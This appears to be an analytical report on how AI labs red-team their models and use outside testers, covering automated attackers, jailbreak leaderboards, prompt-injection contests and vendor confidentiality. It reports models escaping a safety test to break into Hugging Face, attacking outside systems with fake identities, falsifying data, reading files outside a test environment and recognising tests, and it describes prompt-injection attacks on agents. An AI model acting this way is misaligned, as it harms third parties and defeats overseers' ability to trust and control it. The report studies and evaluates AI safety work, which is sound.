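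OpenAI trained the successor, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned rewards for attacking them successfully, and they earned rewards for resisting while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI spent about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs, which come after a model's initial training on text. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that nobody else can use its capabilities.

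OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, using scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A machine can make far more attempts than a person, so the gap probably reflects a lower cost per successful attack, and perhaps not greater ingenuity. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It got an expensive item repriced at 50 cents and another customer's order cancelled.

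OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against it only 0.05% of the time. The test scenarios were new to the model, but it had trained against the same attacker, so the figure is weaker evidence of how it would fare against others. A better sign is that one family of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now works less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and checked that the model wasn't just refusing more. Still, it had written in December that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

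Vendors sell attackers very similar to OpenAI's. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises a custom attacker for labs, trained on strategies from the company's contests and adapted to each customer's policies. OpenAI paid for its attacker alone, although Stigler's argument about specialists suggests that labs should share the cost of anything so expensive.

OpenAI most likely builds its own attacker because it uses it for training as well as testing. To be as useful, a vendor's attacker would have to run for weeks alongside an unfinished model and read its private reasoning. A lab is unlikely to allow that just to share the cost with the vendor's other customers.

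### The same attacks on four models

Labs usually compare a new safeguard with their own previous one, which doesn't show whether the new one is good enough. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

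| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and the technical report. They assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack, so the result doesn't depend on a single release.

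In-house safeguards can evidently stop the sort of attack that people share on internet forums. FAR.AI deliberately made the test easy in other respects. It left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are often the most effective against well-defended models. It also tested only chat, so the results don't cover prompt injection against agents. A score of zero means that none of 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of them could still work.

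The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Human reviewers checked a sample of the automated grading and found that it had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 2% of the failures as successes. FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between several hundred successful jailbreaks and none.

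Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks. But after a decade of mostly believing that robustness was unsolvable, he now thinks defenders have the long-run advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests. He reasons that an attacker has to get a long answer out of the model without triggering any monitor.

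FAR.AI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it ranks. It tests models for OpenAI before release, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Adam Gleave*. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that it found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with both labs to reduce the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have fixed the kinds of weakness that FAR.AI looks for. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because most of the techniques came from public sources that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI could have studied too.

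### Ability, effort or incentive?

In its announcement, FAR.AI says of the weaker results that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." The best evidence for this is that expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI tested two weeks later. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did the same as Grok 4.3 or worse. SpaceXAI could evidently harden a model, but had done so only for biology.

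But biology may be the easiest place to start. Gleave says that labs' voluntary commitments concentrated on it and that the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer there. In chemistry, international treaties name the weapons themselves, and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry. So Grok's improvement doesn't prove that SpaceXAI could have fixed everything else in the same time, and the examples of Anthropic and OpenAI show only that a lab can do so eventually.

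Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest systems to more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic deployed its filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. A lab that decided in the summer of 2026 to catch up could copy the published methods but would still have to tune them to its own models and users. So the choice that FAR.AI describes was one the weaker labs needed to make a year earlier. Lack of ability seems an especially poor explanation in Google DeepMind's case, since it has plenty of engineers and computers.

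Differences in effort are easier to see. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer will answer "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap," while another treats the same finding as its top priority. He doesn't name the developers.

The difference in effort probably comes from a difference in incentives. These jailbreaks mostly harm people with no connection to the lab, while safeguards against them annoy the lab's own users and require it to pay for extra computing. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, points out that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. Until recently, a lab with weak safeguards could expect few customers to notice. Public rankings make it less likely that weak safeguards will go unnoticed, although a lab might respond by training only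 against the attacks in the ranking.

The best-documented users of outside help are Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had the strongest safeguards, even though the labs with the weakest safeguards would seem to need it most. An outside test produces a list of problems, which is much more useful to a lab with a team ready to fix them. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, so Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have already been told about their problems without having to commission a test. More testing won't do much for a lab that has put off fixing the problems it already knows about.

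A lab in this position could instead buy a guardrail and save some of the year that Anthropic and OpenAI spent. FAR.AI recommends filters on inputs and outputs, which are the easiest of its recommendations to buy. It also recommends, among other measures, monitoring the model's private reasoning and internal signals, and training the model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. These require the lab's own engineers or a vendor with very deep access. A bought filter might therefore bring a lab's weak safeguards up to a respectable level fairly quickly, but it wouldn't replace the other measures, and a lab that doesn't consider jailbreaks urgent may not pay even for the filter.

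### Do unreleased models give labs a lasting advantage?

Another argument for building safeguards in-house is that labs' most capable models are often unreleased. If AI increasingly does the work of attacking and defending other AI, a lab can use a more capable model for that work than any vendor can, and vendors would always be one generation behind. OpenAI makes part of this argument when it says that its AI attacker becomes more capable as the underlying models improve.

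In reply, Gray Swan co-founder Kolter told Latent Space that frontier models refuse to act as attackers and aren't necessarily good at it. He said a useful attacker needs special training on large amounts of data from skilled people, and that Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, now does quite a bit better than human red teamers. Fredrikson, another co-founder, added that this was for particular tasks in a fixed time, and that he didn't think Shade was superhuman yet. He also said that models still fail when labs bring them to Gray Swan.

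Outsiders do run into the refusals. Timm and colleagues report that when FAR.AI wanted AI models to rate how dangerous its test questions were, the companies' models often refused. They used open-weight models for the ratings instead, and wrote the questions with a Chinese open-weight model they had jailbroken. The refusals explain why a vendor can't simply rent a lab's model to run attacks, but they don't explain why a lab would need the vendor, because labs have helpful-only models.

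The claim about special training is better supported, partly by evidence from OpenAI. OpenAI had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten test scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used less computation, so a strong general model isn't enough. But OpenAI did the special training itself, which is bad news for Gray Swan. GPT-Red also learned largely by playing against other models, and its predecessor in the Atlas project found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. If that continues, a vendor's archive of human attacks will be worth less to a lab.

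It is unclear how much unreleased models add to this. GPT-Red had a huge training budget, and its predecessor could read the target's private reasoning. Either advantage could matter more than the strength of the model GPT-Red started from. A fair comparison would give GPT-Red and Shade the same target and the same budget, but neither company's account includes one.

On the defensive side, the evidence for the argument is weak. Sharma and colleagues found that larger models make better filters. But a filter has to be cheap enough to run on a lot of traffic, so Anthropic built the main filter in its newest system from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that anyone can pay to use. The previous version included an unreleased model about a third of Haiku's size. Anthropic's real advantage was being able to read Claude's internal computations, which it could have done with any model of its own.

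A lab can lend this kind of access to outsiders. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance so that the institute could attack its defences against biological misuse. With that much help, an outsider loses little by not having its own frontier model. But OpenAI had to do custom engineering and security work to arrange this, and it is unlikely to do the same for every vendor that asks.

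## What do labs buy from outside testers?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it had its own automated attacker and far more computing power than any vendor, but it still let outsiders test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, includes results from Gray Swan, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, the UK AI Security Institute and four unnamed red-teaming firms.

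A lab might hire outside testers for their scarce expertise, for a crowd of attackers larger and more varied than any staff, or because they may notice things that the people who built the model don't. It might also need a result that others will believe because the lab didn't produce it. AI will probably replace outside testers for some of these purposes much sooner than for others, so the future of the testing business depends on which purposes labs are paying for.

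### Testing, reviewing and probing

In November 2025, OpenAI divided its outside work into three forms. Some outsiders run independent evaluations, using their own methods to assess one of an unreleased model's abilities, such as hacking. Others review how OpenAI tested a model and what it concluded from the results. Subject experts try a model on tasks from their own field and record in a survey how much it helped.

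For GPT-5, OpenAI gave independent evaluators early versions of the model, some of its own test results and, where needed, versions with fewer safeguards. Several evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Without the chain of thought, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model can't do a task or is failing on purpose.

OpenAI had outside assessors review its attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, because few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment and skill to repeat the work. The assessors used records of the test runs and details of how OpenAI had retrained the model.

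The case shows that a lab can't buy an independent result if nobody outside can produce one. The best it can hire then is an informed reviewer of its own work, who can spot a bad assumption or a missing test but has to trust that the records are complete and that the lab's staff tried hard to make the model dangerous. OpenAI could have lent the assessors its computers, which would have left the shortage of skill as the only obstacle.

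### Paying for what a model hasn't read

Labs have an obvious reason to hire virologists, but the help they need from them is changing. The 36 experts who took SecureBio's virology test answered 22% of their questions correctly on average. OpenAI ran SecureBio's questions on Astra and got 56%, while SecureBio's own run of its virology test gave 58%. The two organisations treat refusals differently, but the scores are close enough to suggest that a lab that already has a good test learns little more by having the seller run it.

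OpenAI thinks two of its four tests for whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon may now be too easy for models. To test more advanced abilities, it now looks for material that a model can't have read. Velocity Bio, a company that makes laboratory tests for drug discovery, supplied unpublished measurements of 411 variants of a human protein. OpenAI gave Astra about half of them and had it predict the rest. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide what score should cause concern. OpenAI provisionally chose an R² of 0.60, meaning that the predictions account for 60% of the variation in the measurements, and Astra reached 0.40.

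OpenAI has continued to buy unpublished experimental results from outside researchers. For its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), it collected 21 from seven academics, according to a passage that Turner quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Testers of hacking ability have the same problem with published material. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. Testers would therefore like to use zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company told him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead.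 That would be cheaper, but the flaws would be in other people's live systems.

### Gray Swan's crowd and its machine

Gray Swan sells labs attacks on their own models, through a public contest site called the Arena and an automated attacker called Shade. Sponsors of an Arena contest put up prize money, which Gray Swan pays to people who get a model to break its developer's rules. The largest contest so far began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Gray Swan also runs private contests, in which vetted attackers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails.

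The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, though not all of them compete. The person best at tricking models on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a lab probably would never have found by advertising for security engineers.

In the contests on indirect prompt injection, attackers target agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. They succeed if an agent does something harmful, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026 to use as a standard test. OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra with its safeguards on.

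If every attempt had the same chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.085,

which makes p about 0.6% for Astra, compared with 2.1% for Sol. In practice some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so these are only rough averages. But an attacker who can post the same hidden text on thousands of web pages would be happy with either figure.

Astra scored better on OpenAI's internal test than on the outside one, withstanding 99.79% of indirect attacks by OpenAI's automated attackers, up from 96.23% for Sol. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and the internal score is inflated because OpenAI had trained both Astra and Sol against attackers of this kind. Outside scores can become inflated in the same way, because labs receive data from Gray Swan's contests and may train on it.

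The contests also gave Gray Swan a way to check whether more capable models are harder to hijack. In their interview with Latent Space, its founders discussed a chart that plots models' scores on a hard science exam against how often attackers beat them. Fredrikson saw essentially no correlation, while Kolter saw a small one that he thought differences in safety training might partly explain. A lab therefore has to test each new model, however capable it is. Gray Swan sells tests, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the labs' own spending on robustness training suggests that they agree with it.

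Another contest compared several browser agents with gig workers as they carried out tasks on the web. Attackers knew which they were facing, and tried to phish the workers or inject instructions into the agents. Skilled attackers fooled the workers 60 to 70% of the time, and the workers ranked fourth overall. Attackers found only a handful of ways to beat the best agents. Fredrikson didn't conclude that agents are safer than people, because agents and people fall for different things. Some frontier models, for example, will still obey an email telling them that they are in a simulation and should forward all future mail to a stranger.

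Shade is a tool that attacks both chatbots and agents. Anthropic has used it to test how well its models resist prompt injection while coding. A lab can use a tool like this on each new version of a model without the prizes, publicity and willing participants that a contest needs.

Fewer people are now both able and willing to attack AI agents, because doing so takes much more technical skill than it used to. Fredrikson told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, clever attackers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The Arena's community hasn't shrunk, but he said it would have without a lot of work by Gray Swan, which now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates.

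### Who tested which model

In 2024, labs made little use of outside evaluators, though slightly more than critics claimed. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since then. Google DeepMind had let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and turn off its safety filters. But most labs' promises about outside testing were vague, and SecureBio was still hoping that a lab would give it access.

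Outside testing before release has since become routine at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 launches between August 2024 and July 2026 that Apollo worked on, including 12 by OpenAI, three by Anthropic and one by Meta. SecureBio now receives versions of OpenAI's models with the biological safeguards removed. Other labs have moved more slowly. In 2025, xAI, then the developer of Grok, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release.

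The table shows who tested some recent models, with OpenAI's o3 for comparison. It includes tests on the UK institute's hardest simulated corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests on that network.

| Model | Outside tester | What it tested | Stated time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Gray Swan | Prompt injection against agents | – | OpenAI |
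| | Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days | OpenAI |
| | UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised hacking, sabotage of safety research, ability to evade monitoring | "Limited" | OpenAI |
| | Irregular | Hacking | – | OpenAI |
| | SecureBio | Biological abilities and safeguards | – | OpenAI |
| | Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | SecureBio | Biological abilities and safeguards | 18 days from access to final report | SecureBio |
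| | UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on a simulated corporate network | – | EconoTimes |
| | Sequitur Research | Simulated laboratory work | – | Turner |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Gray Swan | Prompt injection | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on simulated networks | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Unnamed partner | Saw the model read files outside its test environment | – | Anthropic |
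| Google DeepMind's models | Gray Swan | Stress tests before release | – | Kahn |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | METR | Working without supervision, and cheating on tasks | More than two weeks for the tester with the longest access | Future of Life Institute |

The same few organisations work for competing labs. Irregular, for example, is also a testing partner of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Stigler's argument predicts this for a specialised service with high fixed costs. METR's work now also extends beyond single launches. Its 2026 risk report covered several companies' internal models.

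### Do outsiders find anything the lab missed?

The best evidence that a fresh view helps comes from two tests of Astra's willingness to break the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a safety test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then designed a test in which a model working on a very hard hacking task could take the answer from a nearby system it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55% of the time, while Astra never did.

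The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra a different test, a simulated hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs. In some, it created fake identities to win software developers' trust and get malicious code into their projects. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

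Other AI models simulated the whole internet in this exercise, so nobody was harmed. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and it may behave better when it believes the setting is real. OpenAI had also warned that its own result of zero was limited evidence, but anyone who had seen only that result would have been too optimistic about Astra.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a different kind of gap. With its guardrails off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product wouldn't have revealed the fault in the model's own refusals.

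Insiders sometimes find more than outsiders do. When the outside firm Irregular tested OpenAI's Astra, the model found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser with up to 64 sub-agents, and after 41 hours it had a working attack on the browser's official release. The targets may have differed in difficulty, but OpenAI could also put more resources into testing its model.

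Much the same happened with jailbreaks. The four unnamed firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though OpenAI showed them which layer of its safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and it added protections against them. The firms may have tested the model after those fixes, which would partly explain why they found no serious jailbreaks.

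These few cases, mostly ones that labs chose to publish, suggest that outside testers are most useful when they ask a question the lab hadn't thought of, and less useful when they put more effort into one it is already studying.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often share a single connection to the model that has a usage cap, so they reach the cap before they can finish a large test. More capable models also require larger tests, which use more computing power and can be too expensive to build.

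Usage caps matter most when the behaviour in question is rare. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had generous access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. The chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^n.

A tester with 100 runs would have only a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, which almost any tester would have noticed. As models' bad behaviour becomes rarer, testers need more runs to find it, so they learn less about each new model under the same usage cap.

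Even with all those runs, Apollo didn't think the low rates it found were substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe. The testing period was short, and in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI got some useful measurements from Apollo, but not a judgment on Astra's safety. Anthropic got even less for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment.

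A short test is much better at finding a flaw than at ruling one out. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't vouch for the fix because it couldn't properly test the final configuration. A few days of testing may satisfy a lab that mainly wants a list of flaws, but it shouldn't satisfy a government that wants to know whether the model is safe to release.

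The published testing times don't show a steady decline. At least one tester had o3 for more than two weeks in 2025, Apollo had three days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and SecureBio had 18 days between first access to Astra and its final report. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days, which gave OpenAI time to respond, but SecureBio received the updated launch candidates only a week before it had to finish. Three examples from different testers can't establish a trend, and the testers who complained to Axios may have been working on other launches.

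Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these limits to labs giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester that wants three weeks but is offered three days has to accept or leave the work to somebody else. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that testing should start during training, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the lab long before its release. Starting earlier would also make the last few days before a launch less rushed, and embedding assessors in the lab is one way to do it.

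### If AI did the testing

Outside testers already use a lot of AI. The UK AI Security Institute used other models to simulate the internet for Astra, and SecureBio uses a panel of models to judge whether an answer amounts to a refusal. Suppose AI became better than people at inventing attacks and grading the results.

Labs would then have little reason to pay for a large crowd. A crowd is useful because many people try many different things, but software can do this at any hour without a prize. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000, as much as the prize fund for Gray Swan's October contest. Gray Swan could still sell Shade, but Shade would compete with automated attackers that labs train on their own computers.

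Expertise would keep some of its value. A model that outscores virologists on a written test can probably write many of the questions, but it can't look up the results of unpublished experiments, so laboratories with unpublished data would still have something to sell. They would lose this advantage only if AI could run experiments cheaply or predict the results well enough to make the experiments unnecessary.

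The future value of a fresh view is harder to predict. OpenAI already tries to create one internally. Half the prompts in its standard jailbreak tests come from an attacker model that it didn't use to produce training data, and Astra resisted more than 90% of the attacks in every category. But OpenAI built both this attacker and the one it did use for training data, and it decided which dangers to test for. The UK AI Security Institute came up with the idea of an internet connection left on by mistake, which OpenAI wouldn't have got by running its own test more often. An inventive enough AI might think of it. But if labs and outsiders all relied on the same few models for ideas, they would tend to miss the same things, and an outsider with different tools would become more valuable.

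Outside testing would still add credibility if it were automated, because credibility depends on who runs a test rather than how clever the test is. If a lab and an assessor had identical automated testers, the lab would learn almost nothing from the assessor's results, but everyone else would have a reason to believe them. Automation would also let a small assessor do work that now takes a large staff. The assessor would still need enough computing power, and for an unreleased model it would need the lab to provide access and enough time before the launch.

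## What does a lab risk by letting an outside firm in?

An outside firm testing an unreleased model for flaws needs access to the model, and often to the private reasoning behind its answers. Competitors and thieves would like the same access. The firm's staff could pass on what they learn, hackers could find the firm easier to break into than the lab, or a rival could buy the firm. The lab could also come to depend on the firm for something central.

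### What a tester may keep

OpenAI tries to prevent leaks by contract. In the excerpts it has published from its agreements with outside assessors, confidential information includes anything an assessor learns about the company's technology, research, business or customers while doing the work. It also includes the work the assessor produces, the terms of the contract, and the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public.

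Under these terms, OpenAI counts each version of a model separately, so launching a corrected model wouldn't free a tester to describe the faulty version, which the public never received. Testers often find problems that the lab fixes before launch, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio published its finding, so if its contract is like the excerpts, OpenAI must have approved the publication.

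Ownership of the work seems to vary. Some suppliers keep the right to use it in research and teaching, while others receive that right from OpenAI under a licence, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work in those cases. Both groups can use the work only for non-commercial purposes, so a vendor that writes a set of attacks for OpenAI on these terms can't sell it to Anthropic. Any publication also needs OpenAI's written approval.

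That protects OpenAI, but it also removes much of the saving from hiring a specialist, because the specialist can't spread the cost of the work over several labs. Gray Swan trains its own products on attacks from its contests, so it has presumably negotiated looser terms, at least for the public contests.

In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, valuable information that its owner takes reasonable care to hide, so a training recipe could qualify indefinitely. The two-year limit on everything else does OpenAI little harm. For example, its most advanced model in late 2024 was o1, and few competitors would now pay for o1's test results. A separate excerpt, on suppliers, contains no time limit.

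A contract lets a lab sue after a leak if it can find out who was responsible, but to prevent one, the lab has to rely on the tester's habits. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some unusually careful ones. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can use it or see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, or a bet on a public prediction market. Even telling someone that METR doesn't have access to a model can be a leak, because refusing to comment on the next model would then suggest that METR does have access to that one.

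METR needs such rules because it works for many competitors. Four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave it access to their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A researcher's careless remark to one lab could reveal something about the other three. A codename keeps what she learns at one lab from colleagues who don't need to know it, but no rule can make her forget it when she designs a test for another.

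Labs also offer some testers "zero data retention", which mostly protects the tester. It normally means that the lab doesn't store the tester's questions or the model's answers, so the lab can't train on the questions and spoil the test. To protect the lab's secrets, the tester would have to keep no data, and then it couldn't recheck a surprising result or defend it if the lab disagreed.

### Meta buys half of Scale AI

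Codenames do little to protect a lab if a competitor buys the firm. Scale AI, which isn't mainly a safety vendor, supplied most of the leading labs with training data from a network of people who labelled examples and wrote model answers. Its case shows how labs react when a rival takes a large stake in a supplier they share.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta and took a few colleagues with him, but stayed on Scale's board, as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta's shares carry no votes, but that probably reassured competitors less than it might have, because Wang now had duties to both companies. In December 2026 he was still both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官*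 (2026).

Labs that hired Scale often gave it proprietary data and prototype products. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans (*Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025). They did not describe an actual leak. OpenAI confirmed to Metz that it had decided to leave Scale (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, 2025), but the news about the other labs came from unnamed sources.

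| Customer | Reported response in June 2025 | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Scale's largest customer | Planned to leave on all its key contracts, after spending about $150 million in 2024 and planning to spend about $200 million in 2025 | Had wanted more suppliers for over a year |
| OpenAI | Phased out its work with Scale | Said it had started to do so before the deal, because it needed more specialised data |
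| Microsoft | Backed away | None reported |
| xAI | Looked for a way out | None reported |

OpenAI's departure is weak evidence about the effect of rival ownership. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said just after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale, and Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. Google's response is much stronger evidence. Google had been adding suppliers gradually, but within days of the news it was trying to move an account worth about $200 million a year.

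The chief executive of Handshake, a competitor of Scale, told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox's expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. The head of Turing, another competitor, said that for labs a vendor's neutrality, meaning its freedom from ownership or other ties that favour one lab, was "no longer optional, it's essential." These executives were all advertising their own neutrality, but the labs' behaviour suggests that it does matter to them.

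A month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 employees (14% of its workforce) and 500 contractors, Jackson reported in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025). It has since found other customers. CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky but CFO insists* (2025) lists two contracts with the US Department of Defense, one for $99 million in August 2025 and one for $100 million in September. By July 2026, Scale expected its custom AI applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, Dina reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026).

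In December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves frontier labs, but said it was still investing in that business. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, names OpenAI and Google among the labs the team works with, so their break with Scale may not have been complete. Faisal also reports that Scale is targeting more than $1 billion in revenue for 2026. Reuters' sources put its 2024 revenue at $870 million, so Scale has survived but grown little in a market that boomed.

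Losing customers may not deter the next vendor from a similar deal, because Scale's investors and employees made a lot of money from Meta's, whatever happened to the business afterwards. A lab can protect itself somewhat by insisting on a right to leave if the vendor changes hands. Google could leave Scale quickly because of the way data-labelling contracts work. But leaving only stops the new owner from learning more. The vendor's staff keep what they already know, which at a red-teaming firm might include a list of attacks that still work.

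### Break-ins at Mercor and METR

OpenAI increasingly relied on newer data suppliers, including Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. No rival lab owned Mercor, but hackers breached its systems.

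On 27 March 2026, the group TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The group had stolen a LiteLLM developer's login by compromising Trivy, a tool programmers use to scan for security flaws. The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but they collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Even a lab that had carefully inspected Mercor's own security could easily have missed a weakness in Trivy, two steps back in the software supply chain.

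*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Court filings and the hackers' claims describe 939 gigabytes of source code and the personal details of more than 40,000 people. The labs had more reason to worry about documents showing how they choose and label training data, because these could help a competitor copy their methods. It remains unconfirmed whether the hackers got any of these documents.

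Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*, which summarizes the lawsuits that followed. OpenAI may have stood to lose less than Meta from the breach, or more from stopping work. Meta could pause more easily than most labs because it owned nearly half of a competing supplier.

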